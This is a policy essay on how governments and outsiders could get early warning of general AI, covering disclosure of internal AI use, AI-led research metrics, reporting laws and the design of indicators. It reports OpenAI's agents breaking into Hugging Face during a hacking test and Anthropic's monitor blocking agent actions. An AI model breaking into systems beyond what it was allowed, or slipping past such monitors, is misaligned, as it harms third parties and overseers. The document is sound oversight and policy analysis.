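Companies can use their most capable systems long before the public can. METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. Outsiders first learned of Mythos late that month, when draft material about it leaked, and Anthropic announced the model in April. In June, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic was still limiting Mythos to trusted partners such as banks and big technology companies, although it had just added 150 organisations.

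Even a perfect test of every model would not show how much a company uses its models for research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges this. It describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can use a published paper's code and data to reproduce its results. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. But a company whose model passes might use it for half of its research or for none. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that most such benchmarks cover software engineering and leave out other parts of research, such as deciding which ideas are worth testing.

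Outsiders can give released models real research to do. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a study in which nine of eleven people expected the AI agents to get stuck on engineering errors, but they didn't. One reviewer, however, called the agents' experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Studies like this help check company claims, though they can't cover newer models that only a company's own staff can use. Sarma and colleagues conclude that outsiders inferring the level of automation from indirect signs will be far less reliable than companies measuring it directly.

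### What each disclosure would reveal

**Training compute.** A large training run takes months, so disclosing it early gives some notice of a new model. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about as many as Grok 4 needed, on 100,000 chips that together perform 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> useful operations per second. The run takes about 145 days and passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold in European law, on the third day. If the company reports this two weeks later, officials have about 128 days' notice before training ends.

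But they learn only that a big model is coming, not what it will be able to do. Epoch had already counted more than 30 models above that threshold by mid-2025, so crossing it is no longer unusual. Chan and colleagues suggest also tracking how a company divides its computing power among uses. If a company that needs revenue moves chips from paying customers to its own research agents, it probably thinks the agents are worth the lost revenue.

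**Internal deployment.** Developers could usefully disclose which unreleased systems their staff are using, when that use began, how many copies are running and what permissions they have. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reported that government institutes had no way to track such systems in April 2025. It suggested that governments test internal models continuously and interview technical staff.

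They also proposed a practical definition, under which AI does most of a company's research and engineering if losing its AI agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. An inspector could ask managers which loss they would prefer, since nobody would run the experiment.

**Evaluation results.** When companies report results only at a model's release, outsiders get no advance notice. If companies reported results as soon as they had them, outsiders would get notice as long as the safety work and product development before release, which took six months for GPT-4.

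**Incidents.** An accident can reveal an ability that no benchmark was measuring. In an attack from 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published detailed reports 37 days later, on 26 August.

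A stricter reporting deadline would shorten only the second delay. To shorten the first, companies have to notice sooner what their agents are doing, which is hard because the agents do so much. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked over a billion of their decisions that month and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people see about 50 of them. The company can report promptly only what these systems pick out.

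### Anthropic's index and OpenAI's "research intern"

In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how much of its AI research AI does. It rates the company's research and engineering tasks on a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, gives the two levels that matter most at present:

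- AL3, "collaborates": AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction.
- AL4, "leads": AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

In August Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records, and says its own models did the rating. A mistake in how Claude judges its own contribution could therefore affect the whole index.

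The 26% figure also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If about a quarter of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). Help with the other tasks adds to that. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Yet in that year's survey, its staff had estimated that they were about four times as productive with AI. Both could be true if people finish their own tasks faster and then wait for experiments to run, although METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

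The RAND trigger is met when AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. A government that had adopted it would struggle to use the index, because the result depends on what "substantially" means. If it means AL3, the trigger has already been met, but if it means AL4, AI was about halfway to meeting it in August.

The index could also change quickly between reports. Going from 1% to 26% multiplies the odds by about 35. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the AL4 share would pass half in about two months and 90% in six. Growth could slow, since the easiest tasks may have come first, but a government that received the figure once a year could miss the whole change.

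OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* defines this as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

The definition describes the kind of task but not how often the intern must succeed. Even in October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, which are much shorter than a few days. In September, more than half of the successes at that length needed human intervention. A manager might keep a human intern with that record, but few would let the intern run an experiment unsupervised. Anthropic's 26% is a share of work and OpenAI's intern is a milestone, so outsiders can't use them to tell which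 company is further along.

Chan and colleagues recommend several measures together, because any one alone can mislead. One is the share of research spending that goes to computing and equipment rather than people. It comes from financial accounts, so it depends less on opinions about AI. Suppose a company spends $4 billion on researchers and $6 billion on computing, and two years later still spends $4 billion on researchers but $36 billion on computing. The computing share has risen from 60% to 90%. That could mean AI is doing work that would otherwise have required new researchers, or only that training runs have become more expensive. If the number of researchers also fell while output grew, automation would be the more likely explanation.

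### What the law requires

In the United States, state law sets the main reporting duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026.

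| Law | What developers report | Who receives it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Safety framework and assessments of new models | The public | By the time of release |
| California | Assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | State emergency office, in confidence | Normally every three months |
| California | Critical safety incidents | State emergency office | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
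| New York, from 2027 | Safety incidents | State officials | 72 hours |
| European Union | A model that passes 10<sup>25</sup> training operations | European Commission | Two weeks |
| European Union | Serious incidents | AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice, depending on the harm |

None of these rules sets a deadline for telling the public what share of AI research AI does. California's reports on internal use come closest. They could give officials useful notice, since three months is about half the time Anthropic's AL4 share took to rise from 1% to 26%. But the reports cover catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company could automate most of its research, conclude that the danger was low, and say little about the automation.

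The European rules have a different gap because most duties begin when a company puts a model on the market. Before then, the AI Act exempts models that the company uses only for research and development. The duty to report training compute can begin earlier, so it gives better warning even though it reveals less.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how narrow the incident rules are. California's definition mainly covers deaths and injuries, and models that deceive their own developers in ways that raise catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company might not qualify if nobody was hurt. If this one did qualify, OpenAI's 15 days to report it would have started when OpenAI discovered its agents' role, so the report would have been due on 4 August, 24 days after the attack began.

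California also protects employees who report serious dangers, and a worried engineer might contact officials months before a formal report was due. Such a warning depends on one person being willing to risk a career, so whistleblowing is a poor substitute for routine reporting.

President Trump signed an order on government review of powerful models in June 2026. According to PPC Land, an earlier draft proposed a 90-day window before release, and the signed order cut it to 30 days after industry pushback. Thirty days may be enough to test a model for hacking skills, but a pre-release review would give little warning of a system that a company had already used in its own research for six months, and no warning of a system it never meant to release.

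### Voluntary commitments

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks each company for internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single method of testing. The auditors' reports go to the company's own board committee, so a director might get early warning of general AI, but the Accord gives the public no right to the reports. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes a line that allows for later changes: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

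Embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work within a company, would get much closer to the evidence. Anthropic promised them access to processes, systems and data comparable to what its employees have, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, and OpenAI pledged to match the commitment. By November Anthropic had begun working with some, its chief executive reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

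Earlier outside reviews relied more on what a company chose to provide. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic risk report, the company supplied internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. METR acknowledged that such a review would not hold up against a developer trying to game it. An evaluator who can search the records doesn't have to know which document to ask for.

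In principle, an embedded evaluator could notice a jump in automation the same week as the staff. How quickly anyone else learned of it would depend on what the evaluator was allowed to publish and whether the company could end the arrangement. Amodei now wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, along with speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement. To enforce such a limit, officials would need a measure of automation they trusted.

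### The case against disclosure

Companies have good commercial reasons to keep some of this information private, because the way a company divides its computing power can reveal which research it thinks is most promising. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that companies report some measures confidentially, and that governments might receive them as industry-wide totals. Combining the figures protects secrets but can hide a sharp rise at one company. If AI leads 20% of research at each of five companies and then jumps to 70% at one of them, the average rises only to 30%. Officials would need to see each company's figure, even if they published only the average.

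Giving more people access also gives thieves more targets. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator with an employee's access would be a more attractive target. The risk of theft is a stronger argument against copying sensitive files to outside organisations than against letting evaluators read them on the company's premises.

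Selective reporting is harder to fix. A high automation figure helps a company seeking investment, while a low one helps a company that fears regulation, so outsiders can't assume the bias runs one way. The claims Anthropic published in June show how much selection matters. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's models chose a better next research step than the human had in 64% of 129 cases, but the company had picked those cases because the human's choice left room for improvement. Anthropic disclosed this and warned that its eightfold productivity figure was almost certainly too high. It did not break down how much of its recent progress came from AI-assisted research and how much from more computing power, more data and human effort.

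Companies could reduce this problem by setting their definitions and publication dates in advance, so that outsiders would notice a missing figure. Sarma and colleagues recommend standard formats but doubt that companies will adopt them individually, because the first to publish takes a competitive and regulatory risk that its rivals avoid.

Disclosure might also speed up rivals. When OpenAI previewed its o1 model in September 2024, it hid the model's reasoning but announced that results improved with more trial-and-error training and more time spent on each answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. DeepSeek may have been working on it already, but knowing that an approach works saves a competitor from spending money on approaches that don't. A high automation figure could also push rivals to hand more of their own research to AI to avoid falling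 behind, even if it taught them nothing.

That risk is greatest for disclosures about methods. Officials who want early warning mostly need quantities and dates, such as how much research is led by AI, how many agents are running, and when staff began using a new system. A rival would learn far less from those figures than from a description of how the system works.

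## How could early-warning indicators be chosen?

An official who received all those quantities and dates would still have to decide which ones to watch, and what value of each should change the government's plans. A good indicator of general AI has five properties:

- It comes early enough for people to respond.
- It is much more probable when general AI is near than when it is far off.
- Developers can't easily produce it without the ability it stands for.
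- People outside the company can check it.
- Everyone has agreed what it would mean before anyone sees the result.

### Setting the alarm early enough

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI-45° Law*, suggest setting a "yellow line" short of each "red line", the point at which an AI system could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Models would need only basic tests until they crossed the yellow line, and stricter ones after that. They say scientists must first agree on where to draw these lines.

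The right distance between the two lines depends on the response time. If an ability doubles every *d* months and a government needs *r* months to prepare, the yellow line should be no higher than

red line / 2<sup>*r*/*d*</sup>.

The yellow line, which triggers the early warning, should be set lower when AI is improving faster. Suppose the red line is a system that can complete projects of 160 working hours, and the government needs a year's warning. If the length of project that AI can complete doubles every four months, the yellow line should be at 20 hours. If it doubles every 89 days, the yellow line should be at about nine hours.

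### Telling near from far

An early-warning indicator is of little use if it also fires when general AI is far off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that general AI is near, and that an indicator fires 80% of the time when general AI is near and 40% of the time when it isn't. In 1,000 such situations, general AI would be near in 100, and the indicator would fire in 80 of them. It would also fire in 360 of the other 900, so only 80 of the 440 alarms, or about 18%, would be correct.

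A second indicator also has a hit rate of 80%, but its false-alarm rate is 5%. It would give 80 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so 64% of its alarms would be correct.

Suppose that preparing costs 30 and averts a loss of 100 if general AI is near. Preparing is then worthwhile only if the chance that general AI is near is above 30/100, or 30%. It is therefore worthwhile after an alarm from the second indicator but not after one from the first.

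| | 40% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| How often the indicator fires | 44% | 12.5% |
| Chance that general AI is near after an alarm | 18% | 64% |
| Chance that it is near if the indicator stays silent | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Average cost of preparing after every alarm | 15.2 | 5.75 |

A government that never prepared would lose 10 on average. Acting on the second indicator would lower that loss to 5.75, but acting on the first would raise it to 15.2. The first indicator would not be worth acting on even if it never missed, because an alarm would still mean only a 22% chance that general AI was near.

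The first indicator could still justify a cheaper step. If preparing cost 15, the government would lose 8.6 on average by acting on every alarm, which is better than 10. A weak sign may therefore justify hiring more inspectors but not restricting a whole industry.

### Several indicators at once

Weak indicators could together provide strong evidence if they were independent. The first indicator has a likelihood ratio of two (80% divided by 40%). Two independent indicators like it would have a combined ratio of four and would raise the chance of general AI from 10% to 31%, just enough to justify the preparation that costs 30.

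But indicators with a common cause often fire together. Suppose that when general AI is far off, the second indicator fires 70% of the time if the first has already fired, because the same new training method raised both scores. When general AI is near, it fires 90% of the time after the first. The combined ratio is then

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.7) = 2.6,

and the chance rises only to 22%. Someone who multiplied the two ratios would prepare too soon. If the second indicator always fired with the first, it would add nothing, and the chance would stay at 18%.

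Sarma and colleagues argue that comparing several imperfect signals matters more than finding one definitive measure. This is true only if the signals can be wrong independently of each other. Three mathematics benchmarks provide little more evidence than one because they are likely to share the same flaws. Combining a mathematics benchmark with a company's accounts and a survey of employers would be more useful, since these are more likely to go wrong for different reasons.

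### Gaming, access and agreed meaning

A test that anyone can inspect is easy to check, but developers can train for it. An outside examiner can reduce this problem by publishing the rules and keeping the questions secret. Another option is to track an indicator that is expensive to fake, such as the share of a company's chips used by its own research agents. A company can cheaply train a model on practice puzzles, but it would lose a lot of revenue by moving half its chips from paying customers to those agents.

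People also need to agree beforehand on what an indicator means, or they will argue about it afterwards. Etzioni's test for self-driving cars was that they drive as well as people. Now that driverless taxis work in some cities, believers and sceptics can disagree about whether the test has been met. A written rule would have specified the places, the weather, the accident rate and who would judge.

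The rule should also include a forecast from each side. Suppose someone who thinks general AI is near gives a 70% chance that an AI system will pass a certain test within a year, and a sceptic gives 10%. If both are right about what their own theories predict, a pass is seven times as likely under the first view as under the second, so it should move an undecided person towards the first. If both had said 80%, a pass would not help anyone choose between the two views, however impressive it looked.

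This partly addresses the problem that nobody can count how often an indicator was right, because general AI has never arrived. The two forecasts are still opinions, so Sarma and colleagues propose testing forecasters on milestones 6 to 24 months away and giving more weight to those who do well. They cite a forecasting experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which machine-learning researchers became better at predicting benchmark scores by the second year, while superforecasters on one platform kept underestimating the scores. Accuracy over two years doesn't guarantee accuracy over twenty, but it is better evidence of forecasting skill than a person's job title.

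### The canary method

People can only test indicators that somebody has thought of. Cremer and Whittlestone devised a method for finding them, which they tried out on HLMI in its looser sense, the level of an average adult. It has four steps:

1. **Interview experts.** They spoke to 25 people. Fourteen worked in machine learning or computer science, and the rest included philosophers, psychologists, mathematicians and a specialist in animal cognition. They asked what deep learning, the method behind modern neural networks, would never be able to do, and which of its limits other people had missed.
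2. **Turn each limitation into a milestone.** If an expert says that a network can't keep learning as new data arrives, the milestone is "continual learning". This produced 34 milestones, from grammar to conscious perception.
3. **Draw a causal map.** An arrow from one milestone to another means that progress on the first makes progress on the second more likely.
4. **Count the arrows leading out of each milestone.** The milestones with the most are the canaries, because progress on them should soon bring progress on many others.

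The first step is sensible because machine-learning researchers know where their own methods fail, though few have studied what general intelligence requires. For the third step, Cremer and Whittlestone give the example of a chain that runs from forming abstract concepts, to allowing for things one can't observe, to reasoning about causes. A doctor reasons in a similar way when she explains a fever by an infection she can't see.

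In a full study, mixed groups of experts would each draw a map, then compare the maps and vote on any remaining disagreements. They could also give each arrow a weight and each milestone a value from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), so that a computer could work out how progress on one milestone affects the others. Cremer and Whittlestone left the weights out of their trial.

Cremer and Whittlestone found two candidate indicators. The first is symbol-like representations, the ability to break what one perceives into separate concepts and reuse them. A child who understands "double", for example, can double a number or a recipe. They thought this ability underpinned grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and the second candidate, flexible memory. This is the ability to store knowledge, recognise when it applies and revise it. They expected flexible memory to help AI systems learn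 continuously, cope with changing data and learn how to learn.

### How far to trust the map

Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map themselves instead of asking a group of experts to do it, which they say limits its validity. It is one of many possible maps. A year later, *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) again used 25 expert interviews and listed a third candidate, the ability to reason about things not visible in a scene, such as other people's intentions.

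Counting arrows also makes the result depend on how finely the map divides abilities. Cremer and Whittlestone explain five of the arrows that lead out of flexible memory. Three of them go to continual learning, learning from changing data and reinterpreting old data, which are hard to tell apart. If another researcher treated those three abilities as one, the five arrows would become three, and flexible memory might no longer stand out.

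The 2021 version partly corrects for this by also counting bottlenecks as canaries. A bottleneck is a milestone that is the only route to an important later one, and it counts even if it has only one outgoing arrow. But experts would have to know that no other route exists, and the history of AI gives them little reason to be confident about that. For instance, language models solved Winograd schemas without the common sense that the test's designers had thought necessary.

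Cremer and Whittlestone would set a low threshold for calling something a canary, because they would rather waste some effort on false alarms than miss a major change. That is reasonable when the response is closer monitoring, which costs little, but it would be a poor rule for the costly preparation in the earlier example. They also acknowledge that progress might follow a canary too quickly for anyone to use the warning, and suggest adding time estimates to future maps. A good map of what AI lacks could also help developers decide what to build next.

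The method may work better for narrower events than for general AI, which no one has experience of building. Cremer and Whittlestone also imagine using it to foresee AI systems that manipulate voters. Researchers would ask people who run online political campaigns what limits their work, which they know from experience. If these campaigners said that voters soon notice they are talking to a bot, language experts would map the skills a more convincing bot needs.

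### The two candidates in 2026

Symbol-like representations are of limited use as an early-warning indicator because it is hard to tell whether AI systems have developed them. AI systems have mastered grammar and reached gold-medal standard in mathematics, two of the abilities that were supposed to depend on such representations. The networks may have learned them during training, as the small Othello model learned a representation of the board, or grammar and mathematics may never have needed them. Good performance doesn't settle the question, since another model gave good directions in New York without a coherent map of the city.

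Flexible memory is easier to judge. AI systems still don't fully have it, since current assistants mostly rely on written notes. Cremer and Whittlestone reasoned that seeing analogies requires flexible memory, but AI systems now solve most of the first ARC-AGI puzzles, which require the solver to see the same abstract pattern in different pictures. Either a weaker kind of memory is enough, or the arrow from flexible memory to analogy was wrong.

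GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games also support them. It did much better with software that preserved its earlier reasoning than with only its own notes. Better access to that reasoning helped it in unfamiliar surroundings, as the map predicts. This falls well short of learning a job over several months, so flexible memory remains worth watching, though it would be a better indicator if it had a specific test.

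### RAND's indicators

Sarma and colleagues start from disputes about AI and ask what evidence bears on each. For example, people disagree about whether present methods can produce real reasoning, so one indicator is performance on tests where memorised answers don't help. This fits the idea of collecting a forecast from each side, since the sides should expect different results. Sarma and colleagues' table of indicators, shortened here, also gives each one's status in early 2026.

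| Subject | What to monitor | Status in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about new problems | Tests that reward generalising over memorising | Well below experts on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath |
| Automation of AI research | Share of tasks automated, and AI's part in new research directions | Large reported gains in productivity, with people still directing strategy |
| Economic usefulness | Productivity, adoption beyond trials, national statistics | Some workers more productive, no visible effect on the whole economy |
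| Investment in computing | Cost of training, and whether ability keeps rising with it | $100 million to $1 billion for a leading training run |
| Abilities that affect national security | Evaluations by security agencies | Broad knowledge, but limited ability to carry out complex operations alone |

Parts of the status column were out of date within months, after the break-in at Hugging Face and GPT-6 Astra's results on FrontierMath. The entry on AI research has lasted better, since OpenAI says people still set its research priorities. Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if major advances come in the late 2020s, and they want monitoring to be more like the way financial firms follow markets.

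Sarma and colleagues rate how robust various signals are in a separate table. Trends in computing and investment rate "high", while predictions of specific years rate "low". They note that "robust" here means consistent and independent, not accurate about dates. Companies might spend just as much on chips whether general AI was three years away or thirty, as long as they expected to sell useful products. The likelihood ratio would then be close to one, and even someone who could measure spending perfectly would learn little about how near general AI was.

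They also doubt that indicators should work as trip wires that set off a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional exams and saturated tests that were meant to last for years, yet no single achievement has changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when a system crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

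However, the same publication recommends concrete triggers, such as AI systems finishing software projects that last several weeks. The two positions are compatible because these triggers would start a reassessment, and officials would then choose the response. Similarly, a smoke detector reliably alerts a household, but someone still has to check whether there is a fire.

The best indicator also depends on the decision it informs. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI systems can do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Governments can wait for wages and employment to change before they adopt policies for workers. But the systems that deliver those policies, such as better unemployment insurance, take years to set up, so governments would have to build them before seeing the job losses.

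### Milestones that AI researchers named

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in 2025, and 22 of them discussed milestones or evidence that would change their minds. The question was about AI that speeds up AI research, so a milestone could be a good sign of faster progress even if general AI is still far off.

Programming came up most often, in eight interviews. A professor suggested a model that writes 10,000 lines of code without a mistake, because it could rewrite most of PyTorch, the software that many researchers use to build neural networks. A researcher at a leading company chose tasks that take a person 40 hours, and thought AI systems were about five doublings away from completing them. At one doubling every four months, they would reach that level in spring 2027.

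A single convincing demonstration came up as a possible indicator in five interviews. One researcher at a nonprofit proposed an AI system that trains a medium-sized language model by itself, even if it usually fails. This would come early, because a system normally does something once before it can do it reliably. But a company could easily stage it by making a hundred attempts and publishing the one that worked, so observers would need to know how many attempts there had been.

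Another researcher would look for models that can judge whether a research idea is good, in a field whose papers they haven't trained on. This may be the most informative suggestion. Many interviewees expected good ideas to be harder for AI than carrying out experiments, so sceptics should be surprised if a model passed such a test. The test would be hard to score, because experts often disagree about an idea until someone has tried it.

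Other suggestions were less direct. A startup founder would watch whether models' abilities become more even, since a system that is brilliant at mathematics but poor at other work may get stuck when it tries to improve itself. A forecaster would worry if companies kept many very advanced systems for internal use. But a company may hold back a model because criminals could misuse it or because the company has too few chips, so this sign alone would produce many false alarms.

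The researchers also pointed out a problem with any precise threshold. The forecaster said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. An inspector can check whether a model has written 10,000 lines of code, but a model that has done so might still be unable to do research. The share of research that AI could do without people is much closer to what matters, but much harder to verify. Another researcher thought any fixed threshold would look "pretty silly" later.

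Five of the researchers clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds. Reporting gives officials more room to adapt, but they still need to know roughly which figures would worry them. Otherwise, they could watch a number rise every month and never find a reason to act. A threshold that triggers a review, with no penalty, would avoid much of the harm the researchers feared from banning something too early.

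### Korinek's four categories

In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, the economist Anton Korinek (2024) groups the signs of general AI by whether people can observe them in research, products, workplaces or financial markets.

Research gives the earliest signs, but the combined effect of many small advances is hard to judge. Korinek gives special weight to advances that automate research. One of his examples is an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant finished a task 56% faster. Products are easier to judge because anyone can try them, and he sees no good substitute for using AI in one's own work. For workplaces, he describes learning about new abilities by watching younger economists work, since they had adopted AI sooner than their older colleagues. A government that consults only senior experts might therefore hear about a change late.

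Financial markets are the most unusual of the four. If investors expect general AI, Korinek argues, money will flow into AI companies, share prices will rise and interest rates may rise too. A standard formula in economics explains the effect on interest rates:

real interest rate = impatience + *θ* × expected growth.

People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them higher interest rates. The number *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1% and *θ* is one, expected growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%. If everyone expected growth to accelerate about tenfold, to 20%, the rate would be 21%.

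Market prices are public and change every day, and investors lose money if they are wrong. But if investors see only a small chance of general AI, interest rates will move only a little, and government borrowing can easily have a larger effect. Investors would save less whether they expected general AI to bring good results or a catastrophe, so a rise in rates would not show which they expected.

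Korinek acknowledges that markets are noisy and prone to booms and busts. The technology-heavy Nasdaq share index fell by more than three-quarters between 2000 and 2002. Investors were right that the internet would change the economy but wrong about when, and an early-warning system has to get the timing right. Investors also see the same benchmark results as everyone else, so a jump in share prices after a new model's release adds little independent evidence.

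### A worked set of indicators

A small set of indicators could combine the best of these proposals. The thresholds below are illustrations, and the lead times are rough judgements.

| Indicator | Threshold | Observer | Likely false alarm | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-led research | AI leads half of the research tasks at one leading company for two months | Evaluators inside the company | AI takes over routine tasks while people still provide the ideas | About four months until AI leads 90% |
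| Long software projects | 80% success on new projects that take a skilled person 100 hours | Independent testers | AI succeeds only where a computer can check the answer | Perhaps 20 months before AI does as well on everyday projects |
| Learning on the job | In its first month in an unfamiliar job, a system improves as much as a new employee | Employers and a government institute | The developer had secretly trained it for that job | Unknown, possibly under a year |
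| Use of chips | A leading company gives half its computing power to its own research agents while turning customers away | A regulator, in confidence | A temporary push before a product launch | Months |
| Breadth | One system matches a typical professional in 16 of 20 office jobs chosen at random | A national statistics agency | The tests leave out the hardest parts of each job | Little or none |
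| Interest rates | Long-term real rates rise by two percentage points within a year in several large economies | Anyone | Heavy government borrowing | Anything from none to several years |

The lead time for AI-led research assumes that the share of research led by AI keeps growing as it did at Anthropic between February and August 2026. A government that needed a year's warning would have to choose a much lower threshold, and Anthropic has already passed 25%. The 20-month lead time for software projects is based on the gap between tests and real work at OpenAI, and would be wrong if that gap changed.

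The test of learning on the job lets people observe flexible memory. The employers would choose the job after the developer had finished the system, and they would forbid the developer from training it further during the month. They would allow the system to use notes, since human employees use them too.

Breadth is the most convincing of the six indicators, but it would also appear last. By the time one system could do most office jobs, many people would say that general AI had arrived. Breadth is still worth including because it would settle disputes about the earlier signs, and a low score would be good evidence that an alarm from another indicator was false.

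Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each indicator has a likelihood ratio of three. Someone who starts at 10% would move to 25% after one alarm and to 50% after two independent ones. In the earlier example, where preparing was worthwhile above 30%, one alarm would justify only cheaper measures, while two would justify full preparation. But AI-led research and the use of chips could both rise because one company decided to rely more on its agents. If those two indicators raised the alarms, the estimate should stay closer to 25%.

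Whoever maintains such a list would also need to replace indicators that stop being informative. FrontierMath's hardest problems remained useful for only 14 months. If a new test takes a year to write and check, its designers should start while the best systems still fail most of the old one.

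## Would a warning be acted on?

Even well-chosen indicators are useful only if someone acts on their warnings. In the 2017 essay that includes the stories about Wilbur Wright and Fermi, Yudkowsky argued that people would probably not respond, however strong the signs became, because of how they behave in groups.

### A room filling with smoke

A fire alarm is fairly weak evidence of a fire, since most people who have left a building because of one found no fire. Smoke coming from under a door is stronger evidence, yet people tend to leave when they hear the alarm and hesitate when they see the smoke. Yudkowsky's explanation is that the alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone knows that the others have heard it too, so nobody has to worry about looking foolish for walking out.

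He based this on an experiment that the social psychologists Latané and Darley (1968) described in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. Students filled in a questionnaire in a small room. After a few minutes, the psychologists released white smoke through a wall vent and watched through a one-way mirror. Some students were alone, some sat in groups of three, and others sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

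| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student | 75% |
| Three students | 38% (three groups out of eight) |
| One student and two passive actors | 10% |

If students in groups of three had been as likely to report the smoke as students on their own, somebody would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25<sup>3</sup>). Instead, most groups kept filling in the questionnaire even when the smoke made them cough. Only one of the 24 students tested in groups reported it within the first four minutes.

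Each student tried to look calm while watching the others to judge whether the smoke was dangerous. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Yudkowsky thinks the students mainly feared embarrassment, whereas Latané and Darley leaned towards the view that calm companions made the students misjudge the danger. The difference matters for early warning because better evidence should help people who have misjudged a danger, but it does less for people who see the danger and don't want to look frightened.

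Yudkowsky suggests a test for people who hesitate to act on a 50% chance of general AI within twenty years. They can imagine that everyone else gives the same estimate and agrees on what to do about it. If acting then feels much easier, their hesitation was not really about the estimate.

Yudkowsky predicted that no sign would remove this embarrassment, because people can dispute every sign short of general AI itself. Leading AI scientists had said, in effect, that they would believe general AI was near once they could see how to build it, once their own work stopped feeling difficult, or once conversation with a machine impressed them. He thought all three would come too late to be a warning. Chatbots have since impressed many people in conversation, and experts still disagree about how near general AI is, much as he expected.

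Yudkowsky also doubted that people who ignore a distant danger will respond well when it gets closer. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which astronomers spot an alien spaceship that will land in 30 years. Nobody sensible would wait 25 years before thinking about it. Anyone who proposed waiting should at least have a schedule of what to start and when, and he suspected that people without one were just putting off the work.

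Later research found that groups are not always so passive. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis in which the presence of other people did not discourage bystanders from helping in violent or dangerous emergencies, and could encourage them. In security-camera footage of public violence from three countries, somebody intervened in nine out of ten incidents. A street fight is easy to recognize, whereas smoke from a vent might be steam. Groups may therefore be worst at responding to ambiguous signs, and most signs of general AI are ambiguous.

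### Grace's reply

Grace (2021) accepts that embarrassment probably makes people too slow to react, but doubts they need an alarm to overcome it. Even real fire alarms don't reliably work as Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person sitting with actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was ringing as well.

When alarms work, she thinks it is often for other reasons. They wake people who are asleep and give a cautious person something to point to besides her own sense of smell. In a school or dormitory, they mean that someone in authority wants everyone out, and the noise is unpleasant to sit through. Most of these effects come in degrees, so concern about a danger can grow without one decisive moment.

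In Grace's account, one person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another sniffs and agrees, and a third gets up to look. Each reaction makes the next one less embarrassing. Other people's reactions can also make concern fade. Grace once heard a very loud bang while in a foreign city with colleagues. They joked about bombs and changed the subject while she quietly looked for news on her phone.

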